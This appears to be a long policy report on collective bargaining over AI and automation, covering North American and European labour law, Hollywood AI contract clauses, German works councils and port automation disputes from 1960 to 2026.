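| United States | A change to a mandatory subject | Bargain with the union | The employer may act after an impasse |
| Canada (federal) | A technological change affecting many employees | Give 120 days' notice | The labour board may reopen the contract, and a strike may become lawful |
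| British Columbia | Any change affecting many unionised workers | Give 60 days' notice and discuss an adjustment plan | The employer may go ahead |
| Australia | A definite decision on a major change | Inform workers and discuss the effects | The employer may go ahead, and workers may not strike until the agreement expires |

Unions elsewhere have more power to hold up a change, especially where a works council must agree to it.

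### Clauses that unions have won

The best-known AI clauses came out of two long strikes in Hollywood in 2023. Screenwriters were out for 148 days and actors for 118.

The Writers Guild's contract bars studios from making writers use AI. Under the contract, text generated by AI also does not count as literary material. Otherwise, a studio could have generated a poor first draft and hired a writer to repair it at the rate for rewriting, which is lower than the rate for writing a script. Studios must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and the Guild reserved the right to argue that they may not.

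SAG-AFTRA's contract gives each actor a personal right to refuse. A studio that wants to make a digital replica of an actor must get their consent and give a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. If the replica does work that the actor would otherwise have done in person, the studio generally has to pay the actor for those days. Actors therefore know more about what they are agreeing to, and agree to something more limited, than most workers who give consent. Some members objected that an actor who refused might lose the part to someone who agreed. The contract also gives weaker protection against wholly artificial performers who don't resemble a particular person. A studio that uses one in place of a human actor need only notify the union and bargain over payment.

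Both contracts were due to expire in 2026, so the unions won three years of protection before they had to negotiate again. Because AI changes so fast, a short contract has advantages for both sides.

Other unions have won more modest terms. Film technicians in British Columbia have a contract that defines generative AI, requires the employer to consult the union before deploying an AI tool, and protects workers from liability if a tool they were told to use breaks copyright law. Much of this comes from agreements that other branches of their union reached in 2023. At the University of Toronto, more than 6,000 staff came within hours of a strike in autumn 2026 before agreeing a contract with a letter of intent on AI. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that the letter recognises a need to protect staff data, use human judgement in reviewing employment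 decisions, and monitor the effects of AI on administrative work. The letter does not restrict the university's use of agents.

In these cases, the unions that struck or were about to strike got AI terms. The hospital workers, who could not strike, and the British Columbia faculty, who chose not to fight, got none. These cases are too few to prove a rule, and the film technicians show that a union can sometimes copy what another has won. Still, the cases suggest that a right to discuss AI is worth much less without the ability to stop work.

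### Proposals to change American law

In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argued that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, but need unions to turn that knowledge into protection. The institute wants Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions and increase the penalties for employers who obstruct them. The bill is mainly about who can bargain and how they reach a first contract. It would allow more workers to bargain, but the insurer could still argue that its AI claims agent was labour-saving machinery.

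A more direct reform would be to make AI a mandatory subject of bargaining by statute. The Center for American Progress' *State and Local Policymakers Can Raise Standards and Build Power for Workers* recommends that states do this for their own public employees, whose bargaining rights depend on state law. The federal Act would still govern private employers.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, also from November 2026, proposes sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate with many employers at once and the resulting standards apply to every workplace in the sector. It also discusses industry standard boards, usually public bodies on which representatives of workers and employers help to set minimum terms. Federal labour law now prevents states from creating many such arrangements for private employers, because courts treat the federal Act as overriding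 state rules on the same matters. The institute wants Congress to lift this restriction for bargaining with groups of employers over AI.

Bargaining with one employer cannot stop its competitors from deploying AI. If an insurer's union secures a four-year delay, a rival without a union can deploy the same agent at once and charge less, and the union may have saved jobs at a firm that is losing customers. A standard covering every insurer would remove that threat, at least within the country, but it would also bind firms and workers who took no part in the talks.

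Employers' lawyers oppose this route. MacDonald (2026), in *Politics, Preemption, Minimum Labor Standards*, defends the federal Act as a single system and objects to state laws and industry councils that bypass it. Employers' groups also oppose the Faster Labor Contracts Act, a bill that would set deadlines for a newly formed union's first contract and send unresolved disputes to mediation and then to a government-appointed panel. The Coalition for a Democratic Workplace (CDW) attacks the use of a panel in *The Arbitration Trap* (2026). The objection is fair as a point about consent, since a panel can impose terms that neither side accepted. But the law already allows an employer to impose its own terms after an impasse, and the Ontario hospital ruling suggests that unions cannot count on arbitrators to give them AI clauses.

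### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to want to choose their own technology. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *First National Maintenance* that managers may need to act with "speed, flexibility, and secrecy". An insurer that must negotiate for six months before trying an AI agent may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't have to, which would hurt its staff too. Managers also answer to the owners for the firm's results, which is difficult if the union can delay the decisions that produce them. If the law required bargaining over every software update, both sides would have little time for other work.

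These arguments are strongest against bargaining over each product and update, and weaker against bargaining over the purposes for which an employer may use AI or what happens to people whose work it takes over. A company may need to keep a merger secret, but it can hardly keep an agent secret from the handlers who will have to check its work.

Hudson's argument that AI changes too quickly to write about is also weaker than it seems. The human review that his own faculty union asked for does not depend on which model made the recommendation. Braunwarth says the film technicians' wording "holds up, but it definitely needs a revamp", which is true of most contracts after a few years. If the technology is unpredictable, workers who agree to it without terms take a larger risk and have more reason to ask for a clause that lets them reopen the deal.

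## What changes when workers' representatives can delay or block a deployment?

An American employer that bargains in good faith and reaches an impasse may deploy its AI agent anyway, but a German employer often can't. If its staff have elected a works council and the agent can record how they work, the employer must either reach an agreement with the council or win a ruling from a committee on which the council appoints half the ordinary members.

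All employees can vote for a works council, whether or not they belong to a union. But the law does not require them to set one up, and fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have one.

### What triggers the German right

The most important rule for AI is section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act. It gives the works council a right of co-determination over "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the English translation on the legal database juris. German courts have long applied the rule to any device able to monitor staff, whatever the employer bought it for, even though the word "designed" suggests that the employer's purpose matters.

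On that reading, the rule covers a great deal of AI. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from a textile employers' association, accepts that the rule applies to every AI system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible. Employers who want the council's rights cut back have some incentive to describe them as sweeping. But Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's checklist for employers, also tells employers to expect co-determination under section 87 in AI projects generally.

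The law firm CMS points out in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* that when Microsoft's Copilot writes the minutes of a meeting, they show who said what, so other people can trace each participant's behaviour. Most AI agents leave similar records. An insurer might buy an agent only to draft letters to customers, but its log would show which claims handler corrected which draft and how long each correction took, and a manager could use that to rank the handlers. The works council could therefore hold up the agent because of its log, even if it had no objection to the letters.

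The employer also needs the council's agreement to guidelines for selecting people for hiring, transfer or dismissal, and a 2021 amendment confirmed that this applies to guidelines drawn up with AI. The employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI.

The council may also have an outside expert at the employer's expense. It usually has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the law has taken the need for granted whenever the council must assess AI. Without an expert, a council of nurses or warehouse staff might consent knowing only what the supplier chose to tell them. The federal law on staff councils in public offices contains no such AI provisions. Some observers want Parliament to add them, although Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, questions whether public employees are worse off without them.

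### How a committee settles a deadlock

If the two sides cannot agree on a matter covered by section 87, either can take it to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on an independent chair. If they cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one.

Suppose each side appoints three members. The six vote first without the chair and will often split three to three. If they do, they discuss the matter again and hold a second vote that includes the chair. The chair's opinion often decides the outcome, so both sides have a reason to make proposals that the chair will find reasonable. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement, and the employer pays the committee's costs. A side that thinks the committee exceeded its powers has two weeks to go to court.

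Most of a German council's powers therefore fall short of a veto. If the insurer's agent would be useful and the handlers' only worry is the log, a committee would probably allow the agent with conditions. It might make the insurer delete the log after a month, or forbid managers to use the log in disciplinary cases. A council that demanded far more would risk getting less from the committee than it could have got by agreement.

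The works council's strongest power is to delay a deployment. Covington warns that committee proceedings often hold up projects substantially, and that a council can ask a court to stop a rollout or suspend a system already in use. A court may also find that staff did not have to follow instructions from a system introduced without the council's agreement. The council relies on these powers because it may not organise a strike.

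A committee's ruling only substitutes for the workers' consent, but it has a better claim to legitimacy than an order from management because the workers' representatives had equal votes and the chair was neutral. Works agreements are also easier to reopen than most union contracts, because either side can normally end one with three months' notice. On matters that a committee could decide, the old terms stay in force until the two sides replace them. If the supplier changes an agent's model, a council that accepted the earlier version can therefore ask for new terms and keep the old protections while it negotiates.

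### ChatGPT in Hamburg

The best-known German ruling on generative AI went against the works council. A global manufacturer of medical technology let its staff use ChatGPT for work through private accounts, at their own expense, and put guidelines on its intranet. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), the council sought an urgent order to ban the tools and make the employer take the guidelines down.

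In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to block staff use of ChatGPT. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the court saw no breach of the council's rights because staff used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a web browser, and the employer could not look into their private accounts to monitor them.

This follows from the wording of the rule, but the result is odd. The employer kept its freedom to act without the council by leaving staff to type work material into accounts it could not check. If it had bought company licences, which are safer for its data, it would probably have needed the council's agreement.

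The ruling will help few employers that want to use AI agents. An agent that settles claims needs the employer to give it access to the claims system. The employer would find it hard to run the agent through employees' private accounts, or to call its use voluntary once it was handling everybody's files.

In January 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled against workers who get their work mainly through an app, who are among those most closely managed by software. According to the decision, quoted in a presentation from the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut (2026), a labour law institute close to the unions, they can elect a council for their area only if it counts as an establishment, or an independent part of one, which requires some organisation of its own. A delivery firm that directs its riders in several cities from one head office may therefore have no local council to negotiate with.

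### Job cuts

The German rules give the council much less power over job losses than over monitoring. If a company with more than 20 employees plans a major change to its operations, it must negotiate with the council over whether and how to make it. It must also negotiate a social plan, which usually provides severance pay and other help for workers harmed by the change. The council can use the conciliation committee to impose a social plan on the employer, but not to make it abandon or alter the change.

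If the insurer wants to replace all its claims handlers, the council can use the monitoring rule to bargain only while handlers still work alongside the agent. Once the last handler leaves, the agent has no one to monitor. The council could delay the replacement and make it more expensive, and the handlers might use the delay to secure retraining, but under German law neither could keep the agent out permanently.

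### France and the Netherlands

French employers with at least 50 staff must consult the elected social and economic committee (CSE) before introducing new technology. The CSE normally has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. The employer can then go ahead even if the opinion is negative.

The duty can still stop a deployment for a time. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ruled against an employer that had begun trying out AI tools before its CSE had given an opinion. The employer called this an experiment, but the court held that staff were already using the tools, at least in part, so the employer had begun to put them into service. The court suspended the tools until the consultation ended, set a penalty of €1,000 for each breach, and awarded the CSE €5,000 in damages. Judges in Créteil and Paris ruled similarly later that year.

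These rulings make it harder for an employer to start using a system before consulting workers' representatives. This matters because an employer that has already trained its staff and paid its supplier is unlikely to change its mind. But the Nanterre employer needed only the representatives' opinion, favourable or not, to switch the tools back on.

Under Dutch law, the works council may advise on a major new technology. If the employer rejects the advice, it must wait a month, during which the council can appeal to a special chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. But the employer needs the council's consent for rules on staff data and systems that can monitor attendance, behaviour or performance. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a judge for permission, which the judge may grant if the refusal is unreasonable or the firm has compelling reasons. If the employer goes ahead without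 consent or permission, the council has a month to have the decision declared void.

The Dutch right covers similar subjects to the German one, but a judge decides instead of a committee, and the employer must justify overriding the council's refusal. A Dutch council with good reasons can therefore keep a monitoring system out, at least until the employer's case becomes compelling. The council has only a right to advise on an agent that replaces staff without monitoring them.

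### What European Union law adds

The EU's AI Act sets a lower minimum. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone it to December 2027 for employment systems.

The Act generally counts AI that carries out an employer's functions as high-risk, according to OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), but not if it only prepares a task for a human and doesn't significantly affect the result. An agent that recommends dismissals is therefore likely to count as high-risk, while one that collects the documents for a manager's decision might not. Article 26(7) gives workers notice but no say, so it has the most effect in countries where notice allows a works council to use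 stronger national rights.

European data protection law gives rights to individuals rather than works councils. It restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a bank loan, that a decision can count as automated even if a person formally takes part. If staff simply follow a credit score, the decision is made when the software generates the score. Both loan applicants and employees can rely on this rule, whereas a works council represents only the bank's staff.

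The European Commission is considering further rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, monitor or evaluate work. In December 2025 the European Parliament called for a law on it, and the Commission began consulting employers' organisations and unions on a Quality Jobs Act that could include such rules. German firms are already preparing, and the digital industry's association, Bitkom, covers the initiative in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), its guide to drafting works agreements on AI.

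### Deutsche Telekom

The best available case of works councils and AI is Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* describes agreements the company reached with its works councils and the union Ver.di over about 15 years.

In 2010 the company agreed that automation would first replace work done by subcontractors, which gave its own staff some security. In the mid-2010s the works council spent eight months studying how new digital tools would affect jobs, then negotiated a procedure for adopting them. Management must consult the council before buying a new technology. After assessing the risk to workers, the two sides decide jointly whether to prohibit the tool or negotiate over it. Management also draws up a plan of upcoming digital projects. A joint group reviews how the company uses staff data,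 and a joint ethics committee checks AI systems against agreed principles.

The agreements also limit supervisors' access to data on individual performance. They may use the data to train staff but not to discipline them.

Call-centre workers could choose whether to use an AI assistant that looked up information during calls. Most used it and helped correct its mistakes. In 2024 the company and the council agreed on a tool that builds rosters from the shifts workers choose, and staff broadly welcomed it. The company was also less likely to buy an expensive system that the council then opposed. Managers reported higher service scores and fewer repeat calls about the same problem.

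The case is encouraging, but Equitable Growth gives no figures for these gains and no comparison with a similar company without such agreements. Service might have improved anyway as the software got better. Nell Geiser, who co-wrote the account, is research director of an American telecoms union, which gives her an interest in it but doesn't make it wrong. Deutsche Telekom is also large and has strong unions. A firm with 60 staff would struggle to fill one expert group, let alone an ethics committee.

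### Do these rights slow firms down?

In September 2026, German employers called for limits on works councils' participation so that firms could act more freely in crises and restructurings, as dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported. In *Flexibilisierung der Personalarbeit* (2026), the Bavarian business association vbw asks for deadlines to speed up co-determination. The metalworkers' union IG Metall replied to the September demands that councils protect employees' health and rights and should become stronger, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026).

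The request for deadlines seems reasonable, since a supplier may replace an AI agent before the council answers the employer. A deadline would do the council little harm if the period began only once it had the documents and its expert. Without that condition, an employer could get its way by withholding information until the deadline passed.

Economists have a more general worry, called hold-up. Once a firm has paid for a system, workers who can block its use may demand a share of the gains, and a firm that expects this may not invest at all. John Addison and colleagues tested this in *Do Works Councils Inhibit Investment?* (2007) by comparing investment in German workplaces before and after they gained or lost a works council. They found no sign that a new council reduced investment.

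A later study of digital technology had more mixed results. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019) used a 2016 survey of German workplaces and found that those with a council had somewhat less digital equipment, other things being equal. But where many employees did physically demanding work, workplaces with a council had more. Perhaps councils welcome machines that reduce physical strain and are slower to accept those that monitor workers or replace them. The survey data are not enough to confirm this, since workplaces with councils may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

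The most convincing evidence concerns a different right, workers' seats on company boards. Germany exempted smaller stock corporations founded after August 1994 from having to give workers a third of the seats, but kept the requirement for older ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Those with worker directors built up more capital and paid no higher wages, although the hold-up theory predicts that they would invest less. This finding does not carry over directly to works councils, because they can stop a monitoring system until a committee rules, whereas worker directors are a minority and can be outvoted.

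All three studies use data from before AI agents existed. They give strong reason to doubt that co-determination generally stifles investment, but a six-month delay may do more harm when the technology changes every few months. The trade union federation DGB itself wrote in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) that reliable studies of AI's effects on employees and firms are rare.

The German government wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI at work while respecting co-determination. Covington reports that in July 2026 it left employers and unions to develop proposals. By December the two sides had agreed on the opportunities AI offers the economy but not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

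### Whom the rights protect

The other common objection is that councils protect people who already have jobs in the firm at the expense of those outside it. Deutsche Telekom's 2010 agreement, for example, protected the company's own employees by promising to replace subcontracted work first. Agency workers can vote for a German works council after three months on site, but a subcontractor's staff in their own call centre cannot. The agreement may have been sensible, and the company's staff were entitled to ask for it, but it moved part of the risk to people who had no vote.

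The law tells a council to represent insiders. The law directs the conciliation committee to weigh the interests of the establishment and of the employees concerned, and does not mention customers or neighbours. The council's duty to promote environmental protection covers the establishment, and the council may sign an agreement on the firm's environmental policy only if the employer is willing.

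If a chemical plant wants an AI agent to control its valves at night, the works council can insist on rules to protect the night shift, and safety law gives staff further rights to be heard. Where a leak would endanger both the shift and the people living across the road, those rules will also protect the residents. But if the plant runs with nobody on site, the council may have little say over the agent, even though a leak would be just as dangerous to the residents.

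Council members may not be free to warn the neighbours either. They must keep business secrets that the employer has expressly marked as confidential, although German law protects people who report certain breaches to the authorities.

Ernesto Klengel, director of the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut, recognises part of this limit in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026). He writes that councils do their best to reduce AI's risks for their own workforce, but that standards beyond the individual firm will be indispensable. The Left party would widen the councils' powers instead. In a motion in the Bundestag, the German parliament, it calls for compulsory co-determination over AI and a veto on business measures that endanger the natural environment (2026). The council at the chemical plant could then object on the residents' behalf, but the residents still could not vote for its members,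 whose jobs would depend on the plant.

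## What did the port automation disputes settle, and who was left out?

Dockworkers have bargained over labour-saving machines for more than sixty years, so ports have a long record of employers paying for workers' agreement to automation. The machines are mostly more predictable than AI agents, and a union can visit another terminal to see how a similar crane affected jobs there. Dockworkers also have strong unions and employers who can afford to compensate them. If agreement between employers and workers is ever enough to legitimise automation, it should be enough at ports.

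| Dispute | Who agreed | To what | What the workers got | Who had no say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US West Coast, 1960 | Port employers and the dockworkers' union | Labour-saving machinery and looser work rules | A $29 million fund and no lay-offs for fully registered men | Second-tier and casual dockworkers |
| Pier 400, Los Angeles, 2019 | The terminal operator and the union | Driverless vehicles | Training for about 900 workers | Local residents, once the talks went private |
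| US East and Gulf Coasts, 2025 | Port employers and the dockworkers' union | Partly automated cranes, but no full automation | A 62% pay rise and one added job per crane | Port customers and non-union port staff |
| DP World Australia, 2024 | The company and most of its dockworkers | The company decides whether to automate | A 32-hour week and extra redundancy pay | Later recruits and port customers |

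### The 1960 bargain on the US West Coast

West Coast dockworkers used to protect their jobs with rules that slowed the work by fixing the size of a gang and the weight of a load. They could also insist on unstacking and restacking cargo that a lorry driver delivered already on a pallet. Harry Bridges, who led the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), came to think the union could not keep machines out for ever and should sell these rules while employers would still pay for them.

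In October 1960 the ILWU signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which represents shipping lines and terminal operators. Employers could bring in machinery, use smaller gangs and stop double handling cargo. In return they paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund, for a total of $29 million including an earlier payment.

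Part of the fund encouraged older men to retire. A dockworker of 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920, paid as $220 a month for three years. The rest protected the men who stayed. Employers could not lay off a fully registered dockworker because of machinery, and the fund would top up his pay to the equivalent of 35 hours a week if machines left him short of work, but not if slack trade did.

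No one ever drew the top-up. Trade grew through the early 1960s, and in 1966 the employers divided the unspent money, about $13 million, among the fully registered men, who received roughly $1,200 each.

The promise also cost little because it covered only part of the workforce. Fully registered dockworkers, known as A-men, had first choice of the day's jobs. B-men did the same work at the same hourly rate but got the jobs that were left, and casual workers came after them. Neither B-men nor casual workers had a claim on the fund, and B-men could not vote on the agreement because they were not full union members.

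Suppose a port needs 1,000 dockworkers a day and has 800 A-men. The other 200 places go to B-men and casuals. If machinery cuts the need to 850, every A-man still works, but only 50 places remain for B-men and casuals. The employers owe nothing under the guarantee, although 150 of them lose a day's pay.

B-men had little protection against the union. In 1963 the union and the employers jointly removed 82 of them from the San Francisco register, accusing them of breaking the rules for assigning work. The men, including the labour writer Stan Weir, spent years in court trying to overturn the decision but failed.

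The A-men's consent was very good by the standards of most workplaces. They knew what the machines were for, could have struck instead, and were paid for what they gave up. But they were not entitled to give up other people's work, and the B-men bore much of the risk. After a long strike in 1971–72, the union partly corrected this by winning a new pay guarantee of 36 hours a week for A-men and 18 for B-men.

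The agreement also helped container shipping grow on the West Coast, which made imported goods cheaper for people who had never heard of it. Much of San Francisco's cargo moved across the bay to Oakland, which had room for container yards. The city's waterfront businesses lost trade, though they had no part in the talks.

### A permit at Pier 400

By 2019 the ILWU could no longer refuse automation at the bargaining table, because its 2008 contract had accepted employers' right to automate terminals in return for gains that included a claim to maintenance work on the new machines. APM Terminals, the port-operating arm of the shipping group Maersk, then planned to bring driverless straddle carriers to Pier 400, the largest terminal in the Port of Los Angeles. Straddle carriers lift containers and move them across the yard, and until then each one had needed a dockworker to drive it.

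APM Terminals still needed a permit to install charging stations, antenna poles and barriers for the new vehicles. Pier 400 stands on public land that the city leases out, and California's coastal law regulates building there. Port officials were willing to allow the work, but the union appealed to the harbour commission, a five-member board appointed by the mayor.

The commission heard the appeal over several months in front of large crowds. Port officials argued that the permit concerned poles and chargers, and that the commission could not use it to rewrite a labour contract. On 20 June the commissioners voted three to two in the company's favour. Eight days later the city council used its charter power to veto the decision and send it back to the commission.

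The council's veto made the company's timetable uncertain but did not forbid automation. In July the company and the union settled, with help from Mayor Eric Garcetti. The deal provided for training about 450 dockworkers as mechanics and improving the skills of about 450 more, and the project went ahead.

The permit gave the public a formal part in the decision, but the legal test was only whether the equipment suited the port's plans for the land. Most people who came to the hearings wanted to talk about jobs. Residents of San Pedro and Wilmington, the districts beside the port, had conflicting interests. Local shops depended on dockworkers' wages, but residents also breathed the exhaust from the yard, and the company said its new carriers would be cleaner. That argument supported electric carriers more than driverless ones, since an electric carrier can have a driver. The people who came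 to the hearings were not parties to the July deal, which dealt with dockworkers' training.

The two sides still disagree about the effect on jobs. According to S&P Global (2023), the leader of the East Coast dockworkers' union showed his members a video in which automation was blamed for the loss of about 600 jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach, including at Pier 400. Maersk replied that the number of dockworkers in the local union branch who were paid for at least an hour's work rose from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022.

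Maersk's reply doesn't settle much. The figure counts someone who worked one shift the same as someone who worked all year, and it covers every terminal in both ports during a boom in imports. The union's estimate is no easier to check, because it depends on how many people the terminals would have hired without the machines.

The West Coast union has since tried to recover some of what it gave up. S&P Global reported that the union's 2023 contract specified how many mechanics would work at automated terminals. Its southern Californian branches also wanted more staff on some equipment at conventional terminals but did not get them.

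### The East and Gulf Coast contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a separate union whose members work from Maine to Texas, went into its 2024 talks determined to do better than the West Coast union had. Its chief negotiator, Dennis Daggett, told the 2023 convention that he wanted ironclad wording because "years after we sign a contract, everyone gets amnesia".

When its contract ran out, the International Longshoremen's Association struck on 1 October 2024 and stopped container shipping on the East and Gulf coasts. It was the union's first coastwide strike since 1977. After three days the employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to about $63. The dockworkers went back to work with automation still unsettled, and talks on it broke down in November.

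The union and the employers reached a deal in January 2025, a week before a second strike deadline. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes its main terms. As under the previous contract, employers may not introduce equipment that is "devoid of human interaction". Both sides must agree on any other new technology, and if they cannot, an arbitrator decides. Employers must add one job for each partly automated crane, including at terminals that already have such cranes.

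The settlement between the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and the employers' group, USMX, keeps the rest of the 2018 contract in force until 30 September 2030 and requires employers to train ILA members on new equipment. Members ratified it in February 2025 with almost 99% in favour.

The rule on added jobs slows the loss of work more than it prevents it. At a partly automated terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, the yard cranes move by themselves for part of their path, and dockworkers lift and place the containers by video from a desk, so one person can look after several cranes. For example, a terminal with 30 conventional yard cranes and two shifts a day needs 60 drivers. If each remote operator handles three partly automated cranes, it needs only 20. The 30 added jobs bring the total to 50, so ten jobs are still lost. If each operator handled two cranes, there would be 30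 operators and 30 added jobs, and no jobs would be lost.

Labor Notes points out that the added jobs in New Jersey will be in maintenance, so a driver who wants one may have to learn a new trade. It also expects partly automated cranes to become more common. The Port of Virginia has 116 and plans to add 36. At one job per crane, the contract would require 152 added jobs there once all of them are running.

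The union won money as well as jobs. Since 1960, shippers have paid East Coast dockworkers a "container royalty" on each ton of cargo to make up for work lost to containers. Employers had been keeping half the royalty on tonnage above a limit, but the new contract pays out the full amount. The ILA takes 10% of royalties in dues, compared with 0.9% of ordinary wages, so it earns more as tonnage grows, regardless of how many people handle the cargo. This gives its leaders a reason to accept machines that move more containers, although they have loudly opposed automation in public.

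With almost 99% of votes in favour, it would be hard to show that these workers did not consent, though there is some doubt about how well informed they were. The leaders had not published the full text when they announced the deal, and dockworkers who spoke to Labor Notes complained of secrecy and asked not to be named for fear of reprisals. The same dockworkers expected the contract to pass. Many members had probably seen the pay terms, which were all they needed to decide.

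Other port staff had no vote. State employees operate the cranes in Charleston, Savannah and Wilmington, North Carolina, and they had not negotiated the clause in the ILA's 2013 contract that threatened their jobs. The ILA maintains that this clause entitles its members to all the work at new terminals, and it sued two shipping lines for using a new terminal in Charleston. In July 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the lawsuit was a lawful way to preserve the union's work, and the ILA then raised its claim to $500 million.

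Port customers did not take part either, though they may pay some of the cost. Nor did the public, except arguably through Donald Trump, then president-elect. He met the union's leaders and issued a statement against port automation, and Harold Daggett, the union's president, gave him "full credit" for the agreement. An elected politician's support is some evidence of what voters want, but Trump had no legal role in the talks and had not consulted anybody on the public's behalf.

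### DP World Australia

DP World's dockworkers accepted a clause in their 2024 agreements, at all four of its Australian terminals, giving the company the right to choose automation. Two years later, their union complained that the company's automation lacked public consent. The Federal Court of Australia's *DP World Sydney Ltd v Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union* (2026) sets out the clause.

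Under the clause, the company's board decides whether to automate and then tells the workers. Talks about jobs and rosters begin at least nine months before the new system starts. The company must give the union the inputs and outputs of its staffing model, but it may keep the model itself secret. If the two sides cannot agree, a panel of three makes a binding decision on the outstanding points.

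Workers who lose their jobs receive 15 weeks' pay on top of ordinary redundancy pay. The working week is 32 hours unless both sides agree otherwise. A dockworker who takes part in an unlawful strike after the company announces its decision may lose some of the extra pay.

The union can therefore bargain over almost all the effects of automation, but not over the decision to automate. The International Transport Workers' Federation opposes any automation without the workforce's agreement, and says the company began its plans outside the bargaining process and broke its commitments. The company may have handled the process badly, but the union has no power under the clause to refuse the machines.

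The clause lets "each party" to the agreement nominate a member of the panel. Five employees argued that the workers at each terminal were a party in their own right. The panel would then have had one member each from DP World, the union and the workers, with all three sides choosing its head from among them. The union had at first accepted the company's reading, then changed its mind and largely supported the employees. In May 2026 the court ruled for DP World, so the company and the union nominate one member each and choose the head together.

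The judge also quoted an earlier ruling that an Australian enterprise agreement, once passed by majority vote and approved by the Fair Work Commission, binds those who voted against it and anyone the employer hires later. A dockworker who joined DP World in 2025 is therefore bound by an automation clause that others accepted in 2024.

In July 2026 the union lost a second case, over moving Fremantle's quay crane drivers from their cabins to remote desks. The Federal Court of Australia held that this was not automation under the clause, because the drivers would still control the cranes. The company expected no drivers or foremen to lose their jobs. The change therefore does not go to the panel, though the company must still notify workers and the union under another part of the agreement.

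The ruling makes sense for the cranes as DP World described them. But in New Jersey, video desks allow one person to look after several cranes, and a company that has moved its drivers to desks could later do the same. The union would then have to argue that giving one person several cranes was automation, after the move to desks had already changed the job. DP World's operations director in Fremantle could not answer some questions about what might happen further ahead.

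The claim of up to 1,000 lost jobs comes from a report the Maritime Union commissioned from CICTAR, a research group that studies corporate tax and supports unions. CICTAR said this was over 60% of the workforce, and counted remotely operated cranes as well as driverless vehicles among the machines that would replace workers. DP World, which employs about 1,800 people in Australia, replied that the estimate rested on assumptions that did not reflect its plans, according to Freight News' *Dockworkers demand 28-hour week over AI*. The Fremantle case gives that reply some support, at least for the cranes. The company could have strengthened its reply by publishing its own estimate.

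The union wants a 28-hour week with no loss of pay, so that the remaining work employs more people. Even on its own figures, this would save few jobs. If 1,000 of 1,800 jobs went, the remaining 800 people would work 32 hours a week. Spreading the same hours over a 28-hour week would employ about 914 people, saving 114 of the 1,000 jobs. The shorter week would do more to share the gains among those who stay than to prevent job losses.

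CICTAR also says dockworkers' share of DP World's Australian revenue has fallen from about half to about a third, as The Maritime Executive reported. CICTAR attributes the growth in revenue to higher charges for moving containers on land. The wage share could fall that far without automation if revenue rose by half and the wage bill stayed the same. The figures suggest that customers have been paying more and workers have received little of the increase. They do not show what driverless trucks would do, although CICTAR expects DP World to keep its charges the same and take the savings as profit.

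The dispute was still open in the autumn of 2026. In September, dockworkers' unions from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States met in Vancouver and chose DP World as the first target of a joint campaign, according to *Maritime Union unites with international unions to fight automation* (2026). The article appeared in The Guardian, the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, and relies on the union's account. The unions agreed to share early warnings about employers' plans and to demand that employers automate only by agreement.

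The union's appeal to the government has made less progress. Breakbulk News' *Australia's Dockworkers Take AI Fight to Parliament, Citing Port Security Risk* reported that the government had so far declined to pass specific AI rules for high-risk industrial settings and had instead put A$29.9 million into an AI Safety Institute. Unless the law changes, the dockworkers will next have real leverage in 2028, when the agreements expire and they can strike, though the driverless trucks may already be at work by then.

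### Does port automation pay off?

Employers usually defend automation as a benefit to everyone who uses the port. DP World's white paper *Modern Ports, More Canadian Opportunity* presents it as a source of growth and more reliable supply chains. A union that blocks automation harms outsiders if the gains are large and widely shared, but it mainly harms the owners if the gains are mostly savings on wages.

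Only about 4% of the world's container terminal capacity was automated when the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, published *Container Port Automation* in 2021. The report found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. They spent less on labour and more on equipment, so automation was more likely to pay where wages were high. Dockworkers on the US West Coast are among the best paid in the world, which may be why the first fully automated American terminals were there.

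The consultancy McKinsey had reached a similar conclusion in *The Future of Automated Ports* (2018). Companies expected automation to cut operating costs by 25% to 55% and raise productivity by 10% to 35%. McKinsey found that costs fell by 15% to 35%, but productivity fell too, by 7% to 15%. An automated terminal can therefore save its owner money while moving each ship's containers more slowly. These terminals were built some years ago, and newer ones may do better as the software improves.

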